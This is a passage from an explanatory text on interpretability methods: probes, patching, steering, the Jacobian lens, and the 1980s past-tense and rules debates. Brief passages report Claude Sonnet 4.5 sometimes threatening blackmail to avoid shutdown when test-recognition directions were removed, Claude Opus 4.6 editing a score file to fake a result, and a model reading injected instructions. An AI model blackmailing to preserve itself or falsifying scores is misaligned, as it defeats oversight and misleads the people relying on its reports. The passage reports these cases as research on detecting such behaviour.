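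A third possibility is that the probe has learned the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" is always 7, for example, and "run" is always 2.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the network's activations.
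3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe. The difference is called selectivity.

The network cannot have learned the arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. Suppose a large probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on the arbitrary labels, while a small one scores 96 and 70. The small probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 26 points, compared with 4 for the large one, so its result is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer, which were popular at the time, tended to be less selective than linear ones.

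A control task would not expose the problem with the probe for "night", though, because the second unit does contain that information. Only an intervention shows that the alarm does not use it.

### Removing units

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing units and measuring how much worse the network performs. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who simulated some of the first trained networks on a digital computer in 1954, found that they could remove up to 10 percent of a network's units at random without affecting its performance.

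This robustness makes single units hard to interpret. Suppose ten units each add 0.2 to a sum, and the output comes on if the sum reaches 1.5. With all ten units, the sum is 2. Removing any one leaves 1.8, so someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. But removing three leaves 1.4, and the output stays off. A unit can look dispensable because others make the same contribution. A correct reading of what a unit responds to also does not show that the network depends on it.

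Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a unit produces 5 for almost every input, later units will have adjusted to that value. Setting it to 0 may disrupt the network's output, even though the unit's activation hardly varies with the input. Researchers therefore often set a unit to its average activation instead, which removes the information it carries but keeps its usual contribution. They also remove randomly chosen units or directions for comparison.

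### Replacing activations

In activation patching, researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from another input:

1. Run the model on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and on the same question about a city in California.
2. Run the first question again, but at one place in the network insert the activations recorded from the second.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

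If the answer changes, something in the inserted activations causes the model to answer the two questions differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a narrower version of this experiment, which Anthropic carried out on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. The researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the researchers measured the effect on the original model.

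Late in the network, the inserted activations may already contain the answer "Sacramento", so a successful patch there doesn't show how the model found it. Patching along a single direction can also create an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose one unit is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but has no connection to the output. A second unit is always 0, and the output is three times its activation. The reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71) correlates perfectly with the concept, because it is 0.71 for the pattern (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0). If a researcher starts from (0, 0) and raises the reading to 0.71 along this direction, both units move to 0.5 and the output jumps from 0 to 1.5. The patch has switched on a unit that the concept never affects, which makes the network seem to use the concept. Replacing both activations with the recorded pattern (1, 0) would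 expose the mistake, because the output would stay at 0.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h:

new h = h + α × v,

where α sets the strength. The researcher then measures how the output changes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring the bridge into answers on other subjects.

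Ablation tests whether an effect depends on some part of the network's activity, while steering tests whether adding that activity is enough to produce the effect. A successful steering experiment does not show that the network normally produces the effect this way. A large α can also push the activations far outside their usual range, where almost any direction would change the output, so a fair comparison includes a separate run with a random vector of the same length. Even if the random vector has no such effect, a direction that makes a model output "bridge" more often may affect only its word choice and not any reasoning about bridges.

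### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published a study that uses causal effects to define the reading itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by the words it would tend to make the model say, either immediately or later. They build it in four steps:

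1. Take the activations h at one layer ℓ and one token position t.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how a tiny change in each of them would change the activations in the final layer, at that position and at every later position t′.
3. Average these effects over positions and 1,000 varied texts. The result is one matrix for each layer, J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

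Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect specific to one text. If a small push along one direction changes the score for "rugby" by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in three texts, the average is 1. If a push along another direction changes it by 3, 0 and −3, the average is 0, and the lens does not associate that direction with "rugby".

An older method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer's activations. It relies on correlation, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer while the model is still computing an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens shows the intermediate step more often. But it can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

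The J-space is the researchers' name for the activity that the lens can describe, meaning combinations of a few of the lens's word directions, typically up to 25 at a time. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The lens is built from causal effects averaged over other texts, so a word it shows may have no effect in the case at hand. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equally strong "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby".

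The researchers also changed steps that the model never wrote down. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. In their tests, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer directly. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it contained some of the answer 6, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

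To test whether the J-space is special, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table gives the success rates of swaps in two experiments. In the first, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, which used 90 two-step questions, the matching answer had to be the most likely.

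| What the researchers swapped | Naming the item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The part of the concept's direction inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 7 percent of the direction's variance in the first experiment, and 10 to 15 percent in the second. The rest of the direction was much larger but had little effect, and most of that effect disappeared when it could not pass through the J-space.

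But the swaps often failed. To test whether one direction serves many purposes, the researchers made swaps such as "France" to "China" and asked for the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

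### What Claude lost without the J-space

Some abilities did not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word was in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in each task, so the network was carrying information in a form that it used for some tasks but not for others.

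In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would not simply block its answer. Removing directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

| Little or no loss | Well below the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 |
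|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting answers from a passage | Summarising and translating |
| Judging sentiment | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that the written steps held some of the intermediate results.

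Gurnee and colleagues distinguish automatic processing, which survives, from flexible reasoning, which does not. The table also fits a simpler division, since the tasks on the left mostly require the model to choose or copy an answer and those on the right require it to produce one. That division cannot fully explain the results, because continuing a Spanish passage also means producing text. But trivia questions seem to require no more flexible reasoning than multiple-choice ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

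### Reservations about the workspace

The study's title refers to a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

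Dehaene and Naccache thought that ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace, had not yet been fully demonstrated in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. Early layers followed the mixture smoothly, while layers from about 38 percent of the way through settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that these concepts formed about six coherent ideas, with several words for each. Dehaene and Naccache still considered it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones. The brain also sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. These reservations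 weaken the comparison with consciousness more than they weaken the evidence from the swaps.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined that evidence in the same commentary and reproduced the main results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considered an alternative explanation for the results on two-step questions: a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital, without first identifying France. Nanda thought this unlikely, and the finding that intermediate swaps work earlier than answer swaps counts against it. But on some of the prompts he checked in Qwen, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

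Nanda was more doubtful about experiments in which the model writes a long response. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When Anthropic removed such words from the J-space, the model sometimes made the threat, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out that removing these directions may also stop the model from writing that the situation is fake, and the missing words could change what it does next. He expects some real effect, but the experiment does not separate it from the effect of the missing words.

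### Readers with blind spots

Methods that describe activations in sentences use a second trained network, which can have faults of its own. Bersia and Gaintseva found one in activation oracles. They trained separate oracles on the original Qwen3-8B and on the copies that hid a word, then asked each oracle to name the hidden words. The oracle trained on the copy that hid "leaf" was particularly bad at finding "leaf", though it might have been expected to specialise in that word.

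The effect was clearest for copies trained only on the word game and taught to give helpful clues. Oracles trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Those trained on a copy with a different word did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35 percent. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and those trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse. The hidden word may have left a trace in all of an oracle's training examples, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

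Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle, and an intervention gave stronger evidence that the information was there. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word rose. The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies taught to refuse questions about their secret. The result is still a warning to auditors, who might naturally train an oracle on the model they suspect.

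An oracle's stated confidence would not reveal the problem. Torrielli and colleagues calculated how often an oracle gave a higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one, with 50 percent being chance. The four oracles' written confidence numbers achieved between 40 and 53 percent. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, though it was right in only 22 percent of cases. When the researchers scored a list of 20 possible words directly, the result was between 92 and 96 percent, so the oracles' internal scores contain a useful measure of confidence that their written numbers do not convey.

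Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection to natural language autoencoders is that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which requires a description to identify the activation but not to explain what it does. Suppose an activation occurs whenever a prompt is formatted like a test. "The model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt is formatted like a test" could produce equally good reconstructions, but only the first is a claim about the model's beliefs. Further training keeps the descriptions in fluent English, which makes them easier to read but no more accurate.

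The method's developers tested it by steering the model as well as by reconstruction. In one case that Šekrst and Geld recount, a description showed that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. They also steered a model towards and away from recognising a test, and the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results link the activation to the behaviour, but argue that they do not show whether the activation represents a belief or some feature of the prompt. The same doubt applies to labels for sparse autoencoder features and probes. Researchers can reduce it by choosing cases in which the rival descriptions predict different results, such as a realistic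 prompt that tells the model it is in a test.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared ordinary linear probes on a model's activations with probes that could use only a limited number of autoencoder features. It tested both types of probe on new requests similar to those the probes had learned from, and on different ones, including attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety training.

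The ordinary probes were almost perfect on both. A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

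This comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers already had labelled examples of what they were looking for, and sparse autoencoders can be used without them. In his 2026 commentary, Nanda still calls sparse autoencoders useful, though limited and flawed. He expects them to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens does, but also more unimportant ones.

### Several explanations for one network

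More than one explanation can fit every activation and output of a network, as the hand-built network for exclusive or shows. One explanation is that the first hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are on, and the output comes on when the first unit is on and the second is off. The other is that the two units together count the inputs that are on. Their activations add up to 0, 1 or 2, and the output comes on when the count is 1.

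An intervention can distinguish them. If a researcher forces the first unit off and the second on, the sum is 1, so the counting explanation predicts that the output will come on, but it stays off. However, no input produces this state, so someone who favours the counting explanation could reply that it was meant to cover only states that occur.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem systematically in 2025, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations. A single algorithm could also match different sets of activations. Interventions rule out many explanations, but in these networks several algorithms could still pass an intervention-based test.

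Another paper by Méloux and colleagues that year, on untrained networks, compares some interpretability findings to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Probes can succeed on these networks because random connections preserve much of the information in the input, which is also why the Mark I's response units could learn from its randomly wired association units. A probe on a random network can correctly show that the information is present, but training cannot have put it there. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, and a random network of the same design is an obvious one.

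### Finding problems without a complete account

Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and lets people change the network. Many defenders of interpretability similarly claim only that a reading, though it may be incomplete, can direct an investigator to something that other methods can then confirm.

Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which natural language autoencoders suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers searched the training data and found translated requests paired with untranslated answers. Anyone could see this fault in the data, so it hardly mattered whether the autoencoders had described the activation accurately.

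The Jacobian lens has produced similar leads. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another case, the lens showed "injection" and "fake" when a model read search results containing hidden instructions. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of that explanation when he first read the case. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them, and to raise many false alarms.

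The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to make a model safe. They found that Claude could break lines of text at the right width even though no character count appeared in the J-space. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough.

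## Does a trained network contain rules?

Interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information, such as which animal spins webs, but not whether it does so by applying a rule. Whether a network contains rules depends partly on what "contain" means. MYCIN contained Rule 037 as text, which its interpreter looked up and applied. The fire alarm with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 follows a pattern that a rule can describe, since it sounds exactly when there is both smoke and heat, but that rule is not written anywhere in the alarm.

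Psychologists and linguists argued about this distinction in the 1980s, with English verbs as the main example. Most verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 are irregular. Young children often say "came" correctly at first, then say "comed" or "camed" for a while, and later return to "came". They can also form the past tense of an invented verb, such as "ricked" from "rick". They cannot have copied this from adults, so many researchers concluded that they had learned a rule without being aware of it.

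### The past-tense network

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, proposed another explanation, comparing language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe the shape, but it isn't stated anywhere in the process that produces the shape. To show that verbs could work the same way, they trained a network to turn the sound of a verb's base form into that of its past tense.

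Rumelhart and McClelland first had to encode words for the network. A word is a sequence of sounds, but a layer of units has no order, so they split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # for a word boundary, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. One unit for every possible group would have required over 42,000 input units and as many outputs, with about two billion connections. Instead, they had each unit stand for a broader category, such as any vowel between two consonants of a certain type, which reduced each layer to 460 units. They also switched on many similar units for each word, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over more quickly to others.

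Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 weights. The network had no hidden units, so the perceptron rule was enough to train it. The output units were slightly random, and the further a unit's sum rose above its threshold, the more likely it was to switch on. A separate, untrained procedure converted the output back into sounds.

| Stage | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | Passes |
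|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the 10 most frequent verbs | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Training on these and 410 less frequent verbs | 336 | 84 | 190 |
| Test on 86 new verbs, without training | 72 | 14 | none |

The network did well on the first ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, it began to favour forms like "comed" for irregular verbs that it had previously got right. This lasted about 20 passes. The network then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs.

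Rumelhart and McClelland explained this dip with a network of eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to print in full. Each input pattern switched on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output had to repeat the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception among the 18 possible patterns was 1-4-7, which stayed 1-4-7.

They first trained this network on only the exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 passes each output unit was right about 90 percent of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of these strengthened the swap, and after ten passes the network was swapping the exception too. After 40 passes it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

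The swap is easy to find in the small network's weights, because input 7 excites output 8 and inhibits output 7. The network handles the exception without a separate entry, through stronger weights from inputs 1 and 4 and changes elsewhere that keep similar patterns such as 1-5-7 correct. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the full network did not store individual verbs in any separable way either. It used one procedure for every verb, whether regular, irregular or new.

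For the new verbs, they let the network produce any sequence of sounds and counted every form with a strength of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for the 72 regular verbs were as follows:

| Forms that reached 0.2 | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

The network never chose the wrong version of the regular past-tense ending, which sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "sweated". It also produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling". Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that a child could learn the past tense without working out any rules, or even realizing that there are rules.

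### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, praised the model for being explicit enough to test but argued that it failed. They first objected to the training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs rose from 20 to 80 percent exactly when the network began to make errors like "comed". Rumelhart and McClelland had justified this by saying that children learn the most frequent verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows explosively. But when Pinker and Prince looked at records of children's speech, about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no increase before the errors began. Plural nouns also didn't fit the explanation. Most common nouns are regular from the start, so errors should have appeared early, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times, beginning at two years and four months, before he first said "foots"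 at three years and nine months.

Pinker and Prince also showed that the dip does not require a network, because a system of written rules can produce it by counting examples and letting the resulting forms compete. They sketched a learner that stores candidate rules and strengthens each one whenever it meets another example. A form's strength is its rule's strength multiplied by how well the verb matches that rule. Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, while the regular rule has a strength of 2 and a match of 0.2. "Spoke" wins by 0.75 to 0.4. When further regular verbs have raised the regular rule's strength to 4, "speaked" wins by 0.8 to 0.75.

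Pinker and Prince were also less impressed by the results on new verbs. They counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as failures, or 33 percent, because they included 12 for which the network had produced a wrong form as well as the right one. If every verb whose correct form reached the threshold is accepted, only 12 failed, or 17 percent. The kind of mistake matters more than the rate. The network produced "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "squawked" for the past tense of "squat", and gave no response for "jump" or "pump". Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated such criticism by noting that children in an earlier experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. But Pinker and Prince pointed out that any adult can give the past tense of "soak".

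They attributed these failures to the network's lack of variables, a central point in the dispute. The rule "add -ed to the stem" contains a variable, "the stem", which can stand for any verb. The network had only learned responses to particular combinations of sounds, so a verb with an unfamiliar combination could leave it without an answer. English speakers have no such difficulty. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, give the example of "ploamph", which looks like no English verb but whose past tense is obviously "ploamphed".

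Other objections concerned how the network encoded words. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network could not produce "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. It also could not distinguish some words because the encoding recorded which three-sound groups a word contained, not how often each occurred. If each letter were one sound, "banana" and the made-up word "bananana" would have the same groups. The network could also easily learn rules that no human language has, such as adding one ending to words that begin with "b" and a prefix to those that end in a vowel.

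### Later networks and the past tense

Pinker and Prince thought that many of these faults came from connectionism itself and could be fixed only by copying ideas from theories of rules. Later networks make it possible to check this. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, a network that reads a verb and writes its past tense one sound at a time. It keeps the sounds in order, so it does not need the groups of three. It learned both regular and irregular verbs and generalised to new ones without any built-in knowledge of how English sounds behave. Its accuracy on irregular verbs rose and fell during training, somewhat as children's does. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that their network overcame many, but not all, of the 1988 objections.

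But a network can form the past tense well and still be a poor model of how people do it. *Are we there yet?* (2019) examined the same kind of network and found that it did not capture fine distinctions between individual verbs. For invented verbs, the network's answers matched people's less well than an older rule-based model's did.

Connectionists also replied that regular and irregular verbs are less sharply divided than they look. McClelland and Patterson, who defended a single system for both, stressed that many irregular verbs are partly regular. "Felt", "kept" and "taught" all end in a "t" sound, as "walked" does. A single network can use this overlap, and verbs of this type were among the easier irregular ones for the 1986 network. A theory with one mechanism for rules and another for memorised exceptions needs a separate explanation for the overlap, such as history or similar words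 being easier to remember.

Seidenberg and Plaut, writing 25 years after the original model, said it was unclear who had won the dispute over how people form the past tense. No network can settle that question by itself, but the networks did show that a system can learn to apply a regular pattern to new cases without anyone writing the pattern into it.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, based a more general argument on systematicity, their term for the way the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

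Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols. A system that represents the thought that John loves Mary as LOVES(JOHN, MARY) already has every part it needs for LOVES(MARY, JOHN), and its rules apply to any expression of that form. In a network with one unit for each complete thought, training could strengthen the first unit and leave the second without useful connections, so the network could represent one thought but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a systematic network. They objected that networks in general don't have to be systematic, so the fact that a mind is a network cannot explain why it is systematic.

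Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists one option, which was to treat a network as a way of implementing a system of symbols and rules. This is possible because networks can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Connectionism would then describe the hardware of the mind, while symbols and rules would still explain thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that the usual arguments for connectionism made sense only on this reading.

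Later experiments support the first half of this argument better than the second. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. A network that had seen "jump" only on its own during training almost always failed on "jump twice", even though it had seen "twice" with other verbs. In 2023 they trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It could succeed only by combining meanings consistently, and it learned to do so about as systematically as people in the same tests. The earlier networks had not been systematic, but suitable training made this one so without any symbolic machinery built in by hand.

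### Rules as approximations

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) looked for a position between eliminating rules and treating networks as mere hardware. In his account, a network at the lower level satisfies many "soft" numerical constraints at once, each of which can be outweighed by others. At a higher level, the result can look like the step-by-step application of "hard" rules that allow no exceptions. These rules describe the network usefully, but its behavior will usually deviate from them somewhere. He compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics, where the classical laws are accurate for large objects although nothing at the quantum level follows them exactly.

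The small network that swapped units 7 and 8 shows how this can work. In one of Rumelhart and McClelland's examples, a unit that should be on receives a sum of 45. It then has a 95 percent chance of switching on, so the chance that all eight units are right is only about 68 percent. Doubling every weight raises the sum to 90, which makes each unit right 99.8 percent of the time and the whole pattern right 98 percent of the time. The larger weights make the network behave more as if it followed a rule, although no one has added a rule to it.

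Pinker and Prince found it odd to say that a rule approximately describes a network, since nobody would call a program an approximate description of what a computer does. The program and the circuit diagram are both exact, at different levels. The distinction between exact and approximate descriptions makes the disagreement easier to test. If a network implements a rule, the rule should predict the network's intermediate steps and account for all its answers. If the rule is only an approximation, the network should sometimes depart from it for reasons that only its weights and activations can explain. In 1988 nobody could check this in a network of any size.

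### Extracting rules from behaviour

One early method did not look inside the network at all. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, describes a trained network by a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training inputs and on new artificial inputs that resemble them, and record its answers.
2. Find the question that best separates the inputs by the answers the network gave. A question can have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which suits units that add up evidence.
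3. Repeat this for each branch, with more artificial inputs wherever too few remain, until the tree reaches a size limit.

The tree can be judged by its accuracy (how often it gives the right answer) or its fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the network). Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 cases. One tree agrees with it in 98 cases, including all ten of its mistakes, and is right in 88. Another is right in 95 but agrees with the network in only 87. The second tree is better for classifying new cases, but the first is a better guide to what the network does. For the horse classifier, an accurate rule would use the shape of a horse, while a faithful one would use the source tag.

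High fidelity does not show that the network contains the tree. A network that sounds an alarm for exactly one of two signals can use hidden units that detect "at least one" and "both", or it can use direct connections and a single hidden unit. The same tree matches the outputs of both networks perfectly. Fidelity also applies only to the kinds of input on which someone compared the tree with the network.

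### Addition on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a network whose weights do contain a recognisable procedure. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

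Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented each number as a set of positions on circles and combined these positions by trigonometry. A clock with 12 positions is enough to show how. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270. The network does not store the angles themselves but their cosines and sines:

| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
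| 9 | 0 | −1 |

Two identities from school mathematics give the position of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × −1) = −0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.87 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5

The angle with this cosine and sine is 150 degrees, which is 5 o'clock, and 8 + 9 is 5 on a clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from this angle. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 4 and 6, score 0.87. That gap is small, and with 113 positions the neighbours would score more than 0.998, so the network repeats the calculation at several speeds. In the table, each hour also counts as 150 degrees on a second, faster circle.

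| Possible answer | Score at 30 degrees per hour | Score at 150 degrees per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead of the right answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five speeds.

The researchers had evidence beyond the resemblance. Most of the network's neurons closely followed the products of sines and cosines that the identities require. Removing everything except the five speeds slightly improved the network's performance, while removing those speeds made it fail.

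This procedure is very different from a set of associations between similar examples. It gives the right answer for pairs the network has never seen, it applies to every number in the same way, and the formula describes the steps inside the network as well as its answers. Nobody gave the network the formula, and a person would do the task differently, by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. Even in this case, the formula matches the weights closely but not perfectly.

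Another network may solve the same task differently. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that modest changes to the design could lead a network to use the midpoint between the two positions instead of the sum of their angles. Some networks used several procedures side by side. One therefore has to examine a particular network to learn which rule, if any, it uses for modular addition.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

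A language model does far more than one kind of sum, and no single formula is likely to describe it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model arrives at one particular answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active and their effects on each other. The researchers make one as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons that does the same work with a large number of sparsely active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features.
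2. They run a prompt and record which features are active. They add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that both produce the same output for this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer.
4. They remove the weak connections and group the remaining features by what they seem to represent.
5. They test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

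When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result from rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60". The other used only the last digits. It contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a result that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 fits.

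The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no carrying. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and to add by predicting the results of sums. Its account is a harmless example of the unfaithful reasoning described earlier.

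The two methods could produce the same mistake. If the model's estimate were ten too low, the model would answer 85, as would a child who forgot to carry the 1. Someone who had only the answers, which are all that TREPAN uses, might therefore have concluded that the model used the school method.

It is hard to say whether this counts as a rule. The last-digit path resembles the table of small sums that children memorise. The same feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, for example where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from the year the journal was founded, so the model had not merely memorised "36 + 59 = 95". But the estimate is a soft constraint of the kind Smolensky described, and the model gets the exact answer by combining it with the last digit.

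Anthropic's researchers said attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even these graphs capture only part of the computation. They are built with the model's attention to earlier words held fixed, so they cannot show why the model attends to those words. The corrections in the second step can also hide whatever the features have missed. The absence of a rule from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

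### Many heuristics or one procedure

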